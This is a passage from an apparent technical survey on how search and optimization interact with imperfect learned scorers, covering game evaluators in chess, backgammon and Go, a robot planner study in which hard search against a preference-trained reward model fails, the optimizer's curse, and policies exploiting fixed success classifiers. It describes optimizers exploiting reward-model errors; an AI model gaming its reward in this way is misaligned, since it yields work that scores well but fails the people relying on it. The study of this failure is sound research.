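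A scorer with access to the game's history would avoid this draw, because it would rate C as a draw the second time. More generally, if the rules force every game to end, a player who keeps the win probability at exactly 1 must eventually win, because only a won final position has that value. A perfect scorer therefore fails completely only if the game can go on forever or the scorer's input leaves out whatever ends it. A learned scorer can also fail in games that must end, because a slow win leaves more moves on which its errors can affect the result.

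The exact solvers in Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer's self-play study show both kinds of scoring. For Hex on a 7×7 board, the solver outputs only whether a position is won or lost, so it treats all winning moves as equal. This still guarantees a win, because each move fills one of the 49 cells and so the game must end. For Connect Four, the solver also outputs how many moves remain, which lets it win quickly and delay a loss. Delaying a loss makes it a harder opponent, because a player with a winning position has to find correct moves for longer.

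A discount multiplies the value of a win by a factor γ for each move needed to reach it. If the quickest win takes n moves, the position is worth γⁿ, and the best move leads to one worth γⁿ⁻¹. The exponent falls by one each turn, so a player who always chooses the highest-valued move wins after n moves. In the example, A now scores highest. C scores above B because C's value is calculated on the assumption that White will play A next turn.

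A stronger discount widens the gap between A and C, but it also changes the choice between different outcomes. A scores 1.9 percentage points higher than C with γ = 0.99, but only 0.2 points higher with γ = 0.999, a difference that a learned scorer may be unable to detect. With γ = 0.99, however, a certain win in 40 moves is worth 0.67, less than the 0.69 for a 70% chance of winning on the next move.

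Preferring shorter wins can be reasonable for a player who makes mistakes. A discount of 0.99 per move is equivalent to a 1% risk of spoiling the win on each move. Stockfish's labels assume nearly perfect play, but the network has to play out the position itself. A scorer trained on the network's own results would rate long wins lower to the extent that the network actually spoils them.

A distance-to-win term doesn't change how the program ranks different outcomes, because the program uses it only to choose among moves with the same win probability. However, learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so the program needs a threshold for treating them as tied, such as the 99% that Ruoss and colleagues chose. It also needs a source for the distance, which in their agent was the engine's search.

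### Backgammon: errors larger than the gaps

The chess network's scores for winning moves were nearly correct but were no help in choosing between them. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, chose moves well despite large errors in its scores. After each roll, its neural network estimates the expected points from the position each legal move would produce, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. An ordinary win is worth one point and a more decisive win two.

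Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that these estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Yet TD-Gammon 2.1, which also searched a short distance ahead, finished only one point behind former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games.

Tesauro's explanation is that the candidates share most of their error. They all result from small changes to the same position, so the network misjudges them by about the same amount. The errors have to be very highly correlated for the program to choose reliably between close moves. Suppose two moves differ by 0.02 points and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The program would pick the better move 56% of the time if the errors were independent, and 92% of the time if their correlation were 0.99.

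Tesauro does not measure the correlation, but other evidence fits his account. A backgammon player can offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game. The right decision depends on how good the position is in absolute terms, so a shared error does not cancel. Robertie saw minor doubling errors in TD-Gammon's play. Experts test moves by *rollout*, in which a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times. Tesauro notes that rollouts by mediocre programs are usually reliable for comparing moves but less so for doubling decisions.

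The errors cancel only if similar positions have similar values. In backgammon they usually do, because the dice make the expected result change gradually from one position to the next. In chess, moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. A network that gives both positions about the same score then rates one too low and the other too high, and these errors add when the program compares the positions.

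The weaknesses of both programs are consistent with this. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, judged TD-Gammon better than himself in complex positions but weaker in technical ones, where a person can calculate the right play. Chess masters who studied the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues found that one tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to other programs.

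### A stronger player that made search worse

Go programs of the 2000s relied on similar rollouts. Go has no dice, so the variety comes from a *simulation policy* that picks moves partly at random for both sides. The UCT algorithm combines these simulations with a search tree. Inside the tree, it favours moves that have won often and gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. When a simulated game leaves the tree, the simulation policy plays it to the end, and the result updates the average for every move on the path.

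Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tested whether a better player gives better simulations in 9×9 Go. Their value function had learned from self-play to estimate the chance of winning from small patterns of stones. When it chose moves directly, with little or no added randomness, it beat both random play and the handcrafted simulation policy of MoGo, then the strongest 9×9 program, by a margin of over 90%. They then used each policy for the simulations in UCT, with 5,000 simulations per move, and played against GnuGo.

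| Simulation policy | Games won by the search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% | 0.4 points |
| Learned value with added noise | 9.4% | 1.9 points |
| MoGo's handcrafted policy | 48.6% | 1.1 points |

The learned value function thus gave no measurable improvement over random simulations. It did harm only because using it meant giving up the handcrafted policy, which lowered performance by 39 percentage points.

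To find out why, Gelly and Silver took 200 positions with known evaluations and ran 1,000 simulations from each. They tried three ways of adding randomness to the learned policy, at many strengths. Too little randomness made all the simulations from a position nearly the same, and too much made the policy equivalent to random play. The best setting was more accurate than random simulations but far less accurate than the handcrafted policy. Yet the learned policy was still a stronger player than the handcrafted one when games started from these positions. Gelly and Silver concluded that each policy steers the simulations towards certain kinds of games, and that the average result is misleading if those games end in ways that good play would rarely produce.

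The same value function helped when the researchers used it to give starting values to moves newly added to the UCT search tree. Each starting value counted as if it came from a certain number of earlier simulations. In an improved version of UCT that used the handcrafted policy for its simulations, this raised the win rate against a stronger setting of GnuGo from 60% to 69%. It also worked better than starting values from MoGo's handcrafted rules. Here the function compares moves in the same position, which is what made it a strong player, and new simulations gradually outweigh its mistakes.

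### Simulation balancing

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explain the result by distinguishing a policy's strength from its balance. Let V*(s) be the result of perfect play from position s, always from Black's point of view. Each move in a simulation changes this value by δ = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t). A perfect move has δ = 0, a mistake by Black makes δ negative and a mistake by White makes it positive. Over a whole simulation that ends with result z, the intermediate values cancel:

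δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T = z − V*(s).

The left side is the sum of all the mistakes, and the right side is the error of using this simulation to evaluate s. With many simulations, the error of the average result is therefore the expected sum of the mistakes. A policy is strong if its individual mistakes are small, measured by the average of δ². It is balanced if the expected sum is close to zero, even if the individual mistakes are large.

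Their artificial example has simulations of 100 steps, starting from a position with a true value of 0. In one version, the two players lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 per move. They alternate, making 50 moves each, so the average result drifts to 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5 in favour of the better player. In the other version, both players lose 0.5 per move. Individual results have a standard deviation of about 5, but their expected value is 0. The average of 30 simulations is typically within about 1 of the true value with these weaker players, but near 5 every time with the stronger pair.

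In a Go simulation, the same policy plays both sides, but its mistakes can still favour one of them. For instance, if the policy often fails to capture a group of stones that is lost, the group's owner will win too many simulations. Running more simulations makes the estimated win rate more precise but does not remove this bias.

To test the idea, Silver and Tesauro trained simple pattern-based policies on very small boards. They trained some to maximize strength, either by imitating an expert or by reinforcement learning. They trained others to minimize imbalance directly, by adjusting the policy until its average simulation result matched an evaluation from a deep search. They then gave every policy two Elo ratings, one for playing on its own and one for a basic search that used it for simulations. A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76%.

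| Simulation policy | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation of an expert | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |

On both boards, reinforcement learning between 20,000 and 100,000 training games made the policy a much better player but made the search worse. This is cleaner evidence of harm than the comparison with MoGo's handcrafted policy, because only the amount of training changed. The simulations' evaluation error also began to rise after about 20,000 games. Silver and Tesauro suggest that the policy had become too predictable. The balanced policy was weaker on its own than the fully trained one but gave the best search on both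 boards.

These experiments used tiny boards and took their evaluations from a stronger program. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin applied the method to Erica, their competitive 9×9 program, using its own deep searches as the target. Another researcher had earlier tried and failed to reproduce the method on this board, possibly because of software bugs. Erica's previous simulation policy, which imitated moves from expert games, won 69% of games against the program Fuego, and the balanced policy won 78%. The 78% is the best of several measurements during training, but neighbouring ones were all above 73%.

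The balanced policy favoured some patterns that good players avoid. Huang and colleagues speculate that playing these bad shapes helps simulations correctly determine which groups survive. They also found that the evaluation error on the training positions kept falling after the program had stopped improving. On the full 19×19 board, the policy balanced on 9×9 won 33% of games against GNU Go, compared with 42% for the policy that imitated experts.

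### Value error, regret and results measured separately

The Go experiments used approximate evaluations as the truth. Boige and colleagues instead used exact solvers to compare two ways of learning from self-play. Approximate value iteration (AVI) looks only one move ahead from each position and trains a value network towards the best value it finds. Its final player also looks only one move ahead. AlphaZero, the better-known method, trains its value network on the results of finished games and chooses moves by tree search, guided by that network and by a second output that suggests moves.

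They measured the average error of the values and the regret of single moves on fixed sets of positions. They also played whole games against the perfect solver and counted how often a player got a worse result than the opening position guaranteed. The table compares AVI with the strongest AlphaZero player, which ran 512 simulations per move. The match score is the average result of their games against each other, from −1 if AVI always lost to +1 if it always won.

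| Game | AVI's value error | AVI's regret per move | AVI's failures against the solver | Match score for AVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Lower | Similar | Similar | −0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Hex, 7×7 | Lower | Lower | Lower | +0.38 ± 0.09 |

In Hex, all the measures agreed. In Connect Four, AVI's values were clearly more accurate than AlphaZero's, but its moves were only about as good, and it narrowly lost the match. One reason lower value error may not mean lower regret is that value error also counts positions where every move leads to the same result, and regret there is zero whatever the player does.

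The main reason is probably the difference in search. AVI evaluates at most seven positions per move in Connect Four, one for each column, while AlphaZero looks further ahead and can correct many of its value errors. When Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and move suggestions but replaced its values with AVI's more accurate ones, the search made fewer errors in both games at every number of simulations they tried.

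A player with low regret on test positions can also fail often in whole games. If it makes a decisive mistake in 2% of positions, it will make at least one such mistake in about a third of games with 20 such decisions, and a perfect opponent will exploit every one. The test positions may also differ from those that come up in play. For Connect Four, the researchers therefore used two sets, one from random games and one from nearly perfect games.

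The researchers found a similar pattern in artificial games with known values. AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's in all of them, but its moves had a smaller advantage in long games with only two choices per turn, where search can make up for poor values. In Othello and 9×9 Go, which are too large to solve exactly, AVI looked one move ahead and lost to the published AlphaZero-style players from the MiniZero project. But those players became stronger when their search used AVI's values.

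AVI's values were also more stable than theory might suggest. Training a network on the maximum of its own noisy predictions can steadily inflate its values because of the optimizer's curse. Boige and colleagues saw no such breakdown in 20 training runs on each of the two solved games. They suggest that the errors partly cancel because the players have opposite interests. If a position looks too good for the player to move, the position before it looks too bad for the opponent, so the error changes sign at each step back instead of building up. They did not test this hypothesis.

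## A robot planner that searches against human preference labels

For many robot tasks, no exact solver or strong engine exists to supply scores. Developers can instead show people pairs of short recordings, ask which is better and train a reward model on the answers. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when a robot searches for movements that such a model scores highly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it. In their starkest result, the reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, but the robot failed all 20 attempts to open a drawer. The simple policy that the search started from opened it in all 10 of its attempts.

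### How the planner works

The search starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates demonstrations. For the robot-arm tasks, Bakshi and Bose trained it on ten scripted demonstrations. The planner uses a standard method called MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which repeats these steps throughout the task:

1. Simulate the cloned policy for 20 steps to get a base plan.
2. Make 256 variations of this plan, called proposals, by adding random noise to its actions.
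3. Simulate each proposal and add up the scorer's rewards over the 20 steps.
4. Give each proposal a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is a setting called the temperature.
5. Average the proposals by weight, execute the first action of the average and start again from the new state.

The temperature λ determines how strongly the planner follows the scorer. A proposal that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight at λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At λ = 0.01, which they call hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner in effect executes the top-scoring proposal. At an extremely high temperature, every proposal has the same weight and the scorer has no influence. This setting, *uniform averaging*, does slightly worse than the cloned policy on the arm tasks because the arm's limits cut off some of the noise and the rest no longer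 averages to zero.

The scorer is a small neural network that outputs a reward for each step. It learns from a person's preferences between pairs of recorded segments. If the rewards in the two segments add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), and training adjusts the rewards to fit the recorded preferences. For a pair that the person can't tell apart, the target probability is 1/2.

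Bakshi and Bose used three kinds of labels. For the arm tasks, a simulated labeller compared segments of 50 steps and agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. The researchers also labelled some of these pairs themselves, without knowing which segment had the higher return. One of them labelled 300 drawer pairs, answered "can't tell" for 55, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the researchers used 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons, which agreed with the true ranking on only 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively.

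The true return is the sum of the rewards built into each simulated task. The planner simulated its proposals with the same physics engine that ran the task, so wrong predictions of the robot's movements can't explain the failures.

### Harder search, lower returns

The table gives average true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the arm tasks. The perfect scorer is the true reward.

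| Task and labels | Held-out accuracy | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 300 human | 0.97 | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 0.88 | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 0.84 | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |
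| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowdsourced | 0.75 | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowdsourced | 0.77 | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

Hard search with the perfect scorer beat the cloned policy on the drawer task and on plate-slide, where the arm pushes a plate into a goal. So the planner works on these tasks when its scores are right. With the human labels for the drawer task, the gentlest search did as well as uniform averaging, but at every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In a recorded episode, the hand pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

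The 20 runs combine different scorers and starting positions, but all the scorers learned from the same 300 answers. The result is therefore reliable for this set of labels but is weaker evidence of how often another person's labels would fail. The accuracy of 0.97 was measured on only 30 pairs, the held-out 10% of the 300. Adding the second researcher's labels, for a total of 500, did not help.

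Hard search on plate-slide scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs, so human labels were not always worse. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search scored 948 on the drawer task, above the cloned policy, but its plate-slide score fell to 319.

The results for the walking robots are harder to interpret. On Hopper, harder search lowered return even with the perfect scorer, from 575 to 396, because the robot often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. Some of the loss with the learned scorer must therefore come from the planner. On HalfCheetah, harder search clearly lowered return with the learned scorer (480 to 262) and raised it with the perfect one (884 to 980). It is less certain that hard search was also worse than the cloned policy, because the averages in the table cover different sets of starting positions. In five runs that compared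 the two from the same starts, hard search scored 98 points higher.

Search helped on a fifth task, which was opening a window. Uniform averaging scored 295 and hard search scored 375 to 392, depending on the number of labels. But the cloned policy scored 372 without any planner, so most of this improvement only offset the noise the planner had added.

### Pairs that people could not tell apart

Since the human drawer labels were almost all correct, Bakshi and Bose looked at the 55 pairs without a decision. They trained new scorers on the same 300 pairs with different labels. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they ordered every pair by its true return, and also in 6 of 10 when they left out 55 pairs at random. It never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 undecided pairs and ordered the rest by true return, so the problem was losing those particular pairs. Even with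 all 300 pairs ordered correctly, hard search did worse than no search, which suggests that 300 pairs were too few in any case.

A pair is easy to judge when one segment shows the arm opening the drawer and the other shows it moving elsewhere. A scorer can learn roughly what success looks like from such pairs. A difference of a few centimetres in the hand's position is much harder for a person to see, and the human-label scorer barely penalized distance between the hand and the handle. But the planner's 256 proposals are variations of the same 20 steps, so nearly all of its comparisons are close. The held-out test did not reveal this problem because a tie has no correct answer for the scorer to predict, so accuracy mainly reflects the clear pairs.

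One of the researchers later compared 100 pairs of the planner's own drawer proposals. The researcher could not choose a better proposal in 68 pairs and agreed with the true return on 16 of the other 32, the rate expected by chance. Both researchers had agreed with the true ranking on nearly 98% of the recorded segments that they could decide.

The 32 answers were not random. In 14 of these pairs, one plan opened the drawer over a millimetre further than the other, and the researcher chose that plan 13 times. The true return over the 20 steps favoured that plan only 6 times, because the reward was mostly for bringing the hand closer to the handle. Some of the disagreement may come from this odd feature of the benchmark's reward over short periods rather than from human mistakes. That feature can't explain the main result, because a drawer that stays shut is a failure by either standard.

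### Correlation on the planner's own proposals

To test the scorers on the comparisons the planner makes, Bakshi and Bose stopped the cloned policy at 150 to 200 states per task. At each state they generated the 256 proposals, simulated them all, and calculated the correlation between the learned and true returns. Like an AUROC calculated within a state, this correlation is unaffected by any error that all the proposals share.

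| Scorer | Held-out accuracy | Correlation per step, labelled data | Correlation, planner's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 0.97 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Drawer, 2,000 synthetic | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Window-open, 500 synthetic | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowdsourced | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
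| Hopper, 2,000 crowdsourced | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 0.88 and a correlation of 0.88 on its labelled data, but its correlation on the proposals was only 0.07. Increasing the number of synthetic labels to 2,000 slightly lowered the held-out accuracy but more than doubled the correlation on the proposals, so a developer who chose between the two drawer scorers by accuracy would pick the worse one for planning. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on its labelled data, yet it ranked the proposals best of all.

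A positive correlation is not enough to make search worthwhile. Plate-slide had a higher correlation than window-open, but hard search hurt on plate-slide and helped on window-open. Part of the reason is how much worse the noise made the proposals. On plate-slide, the average proposal was 2.16 standard deviations worse than the base plan, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of true returns among the proposals. Choosing by score gained back only 0.85 standard deviations. On window-open, the average proposal was only 0.33 worse, and choosing by score gained 0.98. On plate-slide, as in the LIBERO-Plus experiment, the search replaced a good default with a choice from a worse pool.

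This comparison covers only 20 steps from states that the cloned policy visits, so it doesn't fully predict an episode's result. With 2,000 labels on the drawer, choosing by score recovered 0.43 of the 0.91 lost to the noise, yet hard search beat the cloned policy over whole episodes.

Bakshi and Bose also measured the effect of selection at every state during hard search and added it up over each episode. On the drawer, the total was +632 points with the perfect scorer, −151 with 500 synthetic labels and −373 with human labels. The negative totals mean that the plans chosen using either set of labels were worse than the average proposal. One reason is that bad choices lead to unfamiliar states. On the drawer and plate-slide, the scorers ranked proposals less well at the states that hard search reached than at those on the cloned policy's path.

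On plate-slide, the selection total stayed positive. The loss came later in the episode, because plans that were better over 20 steps led to worse results afterward. Even a scorer that ranked the 20-step plans perfectly would not fully remove this error.

### A bound on the loss

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how far a scorer can mislead the planner at one state. Let wᵢ be the weight of proposal i, scaled so that the average weight is 1, and let eᵢ be the scorer's error on that proposal. The estimated gain is the weighted average of the scores minus their plain average, and the true gain is the same difference for the true returns. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

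estimated gain − true gain = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē),

where N is the number of proposals and ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most the standard deviation of the errors times the standard deviation of the weights:

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · s.

Here σₑ is the *error spread* and s is the *distance moved*. An error that is the same for every proposal does not add to σₑ, so it does no harm, as in TD-Gammon. If the planner gives all proposals equal weight, s is 0. If it splits the weight equally among the best k of N proposals, s = √(N/k − 1), which is 1 for the best half and about 16 for the single best of 256.

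Suppose the scores of 256 proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the error spread is 0.5. Averaging the best half gives an estimated gain of 0.8, so the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. Executing only the top proposal gives a larger estimated gain of about 2.8, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. This worst case occurs when the scorer overrates the top proposal by 8 and scores the others almost perfectly.

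The same inequality shows when no gain can be guaranteed. The estimated gain is at most the spread of the scores times s, so the guaranteed gain is at most

(score spread − error spread) × s.

If the error spread is at least as large as the score spread, this is never positive. The best guarantee is then zero, which the planner gets by not searching.

If the error spread is smaller, the planner gets the best guarantee by weighting each proposal in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff and giving zero weight to proposals below it. Bakshi and Bose call these χ² weights. They prove that the planner should lower the temperature until λ × s equals the error spread.

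Preference labels don't fix the scale of the true return, so Bakshi and Bose rescale the return to fit the scores as closely as possible. If ρ is the correlation between the two on the proposals, the spread of the errors becomes √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. They can then guarantee some gain whenever ρ is positive, but none if ρ is zero or negative. For the human-label drawer scorer, ρ was zero or negative on average.

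A guarantee of this kind covers every possible error with a given spread, including errors that favour exactly the plans the planner picks. Actual errors are usually less harmful, so hard search can help on average even when its guarantee is far below zero. The bound compares the chosen plans only with the average proposal, and it does not cover any loss caused by the noise or effects beyond the 20 steps.

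### The optimizer's curse and overrated states

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the tendency for the highest-scoring option to be overestimated. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. An analyst who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

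The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixes a simulation error in the original paper. The first column is the gap in true value between each option and the next best, in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between options | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
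|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

An analyst can be disappointed by the result and still have made a good choice. Suppose three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, so the gap is 1. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Even if every mistake led to the worst option, the average true value would be 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, compared with 0 for a random pick.

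The usual remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler also used, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). It pulls each estimate towards the typical value for such options, and pulls noisier estimates further. If the estimates are equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, the gaps between estimates shrink in proportion and their order stays the same, so the analyst has realistic expectations but picks the same option. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

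Bakshi and Bose distinguish the curse from a second problem, in which the search reaches states that the scorer overrates. They compare the scorer's ratings of the episodes the robot carried out under gentle and hard search. If plans win because of lucky errors, their high scores should fade as the robot re-plans at each step. On plate-slide and with the human drawer labels, harder search lowered both the scorer's rating and the true return. With 500 synthetic drawer labels, harder search raised the rating but lowered the true return. In one such episode, the hand moved to a part of the workspace absent from the labelled data, where the scorer gave it high rewards.

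They present these two patterns as an interpretation, not as proven mechanisms. The curse alone cannot fully explain the human-label drawer scorer's results. Independent errors of equal size make the chosen plan do worse than its score predicted, but on average no worse than a random choice, whereas this scorer's choices scored 373 points per episode lower than the average proposal. Its errors must have systematically favoured worse plans, which fits its weak penalty for staying away from the handle.

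Unfamiliar states are also not always a problem. On window-open, most of the states the robot visited were unlike the labelled data even without search, but search still helped.

### Comparing the fixes

All the planners in this table except the cloned policy use a learned scorer. The calibrated planner sets its own temperature, and its results are averages over five separate calibrations.

| Planner | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, 300 human | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
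|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) | 412 | 502 |
| Hard search, no fix | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) | 262 | 356 |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) | 295 | 374 |
| Automatic temperature | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) | 521 | 569 |
| Calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) | 357 | 539 |

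The *cautious ensemble* consists of five scorers trained on the same labels, and its score is their average minus the standard deviation of their scores. This helped with the synthetic drawer labels, where the scorers disagreed about the unfamiliar states the search reached, but it hardly helped with the human labels. Scorers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement underestimated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

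Gentler search limits the damage from any kind of error. Within each task, the true return depended mostly on how far the planner's weights had moved from equal weighting. At equal distance, χ² weights and the standard exponential weights gave similar returns, so the advantage of χ² weights at a given temperature comes mainly from staying closer to equal weighting. The *automatic temperature* in the table uses χ² weights and searches less when the five scorers disagree more. It was the best fix for the walking robots, but it also failed with the human drawer labels. A planner that optimized harder, by repeatedly narrowing its search around the best-scoring plans, did better than any other with the perfect scorer, but with learned scorers it never succeeded on plate-slide and scored below 80.

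The *calibration rule* estimates the correlation ρ from 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. A person ranks the two proposals in each pair, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way. Inverting the formula for the chance of a correct order gives ρ = sin(π(c − 1/2)). For example, if c is 65%, ρ is 0.45 and the error spread is about 89% of the score spread. The planner lowers the temperature only until λ × s reaches the error spread. If c is 50% or less, the planner does not search.

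When an oracle ranked the pairs by true return, this rule was the safest fix. With these synthetic labels, the arm succeeded in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. But much of this safety came from ignoring the scorer. With the human drawer labels, all five calibrations turned the search off. With 500 synthetic drawer labels, a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to a c of only 52%, and a sample of 100 pairs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The planner therefore hardly searched, and it scored 840, slightly below the 852 from uniform averaging. On both arm tasks, the cloned policy had a higher return without a planner than with this rule. The rule beat the cloned policy on Hopper, where the scorer ranked proposals well. On window-open, it scored about 110 points lower than hard search with the same five scorers because it relied less on them.

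A real robot has no oracle, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When one researcher ranked them for a drawer scorer trained on that researcher's own labels, the calibrated planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. The scorer shared the researcher's bias, so their agreement made the scorer look better than it was. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and succeeded in all 10 runs. Ties also made the scorer look better than it was, because each researcher called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining pairs were clearer and so easier to order correctly. After a correction for ties, the planner also succeeded in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings.

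On the drawer task, the most helpful change was to label the planner's own behaviour. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 synthetic labels, ran the planner with it for 20 episodes, and then added 250 labels on pairs that included segments from those episodes. Hard search then scored 834 and opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 504 and 11 of 20 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, and every run succeeded. This was better than the cloned policy and about as good as training on 2,000 ordinary labels. The new labels covered places that the scorer had overrated and that ordinary data did not include. They tested this only on the drawer and only with synthetic labels.

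### Best-of-N and other checks

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N selection, in which a scorer picks from N noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action. They trained scorers for this test on synthetic comparisons of noisy actions. With N = 1 the scorer has no influence, so that result is the baseline for choosing at random.

A single noisy action returned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on plate-slide. With a scorer trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 candidates lowered the returns to 530 and 375, and on plate-slide even four candidates lowered the return. All the candidates came from the same noise, so a worse pool can't explain why selection did worse than a random pick. With 2,000 training pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every number of candidates tested.

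Two further experiments tested whether the main result depends on the exact simulator or the type of scorer. When the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements, harder search lowered the return from 842 to 650 on the drawer task and from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah, while the perfect scorer still beat the cloned policy. A scorer that judged camera images was about as accurate on held-out pairs as the one that used the robot's state (0.87 versus 0.88), but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

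All of these experiments used simulated robots and small networks, and most of the averages come from only ten runs. The two researchers provided the human labels for the arm tasks, and they labeled only the drawer and plate-slide tasks. Larger scorers with more labels might rank close proposals better, as the 2,000-label drawer results suggest, but the plate-slide results show that more labels are not always enough.

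## Visual success classifiers as rewards for robot policies

The planner in the previous section used a learned scorer to choose movements while the robot was acting. Developers can also use a scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning, and its errors then affect what the policy learns. For robots, the scorer is often a *success classifier*, a network that takes camera images and outputs the probability p that the robot has completed the task. The reward can be log p, or 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

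In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) described event-based control, in which the designer supplies examples of a desired event, such as a block reaching a target, and the policy learns to make that event likely. They warned that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. A simple classifier learns to tell success examples from states that a random policy visited. During training, the policy can reach states unlike either group, where the classifier's output is unreliable.

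Their remedy, VICE, retrains the classifier after every round of policy training and uses the policy's latest states as negative examples. If the policy reaches a state that wrongly gets a high score, that state becomes a negative example and its score falls. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 m away. It finished an average of 2.71 m from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 m with VICE.

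However, VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, including real successes. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. If 10% of the policy's states are successes, an ideal classifier gives a successful state a success probability of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If 90% are, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes how, in a closely related method, once the positive and negative examples look alike, the classifier can reduce its training error only by picking up details unrelated to the task.

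Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, instead asked a person to label the states that the classifier scored highest, 25 to 75 of them per training run on a real robot. Training pushes the policy toward states with high scores, so the errors it exploits are false positives. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) likewise found that false positive rewards damage learning much more than false negative ones.

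Fixed classifiers can also work well if developers choose the negative examples carefully. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier per task and reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of robot training. Their method also relied on demonstrations and human corrections, so the classifier alone doesn't explain these results. *PAKT* (2026) uses about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task and deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module touching the wrong slot.

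### Reward models for any task

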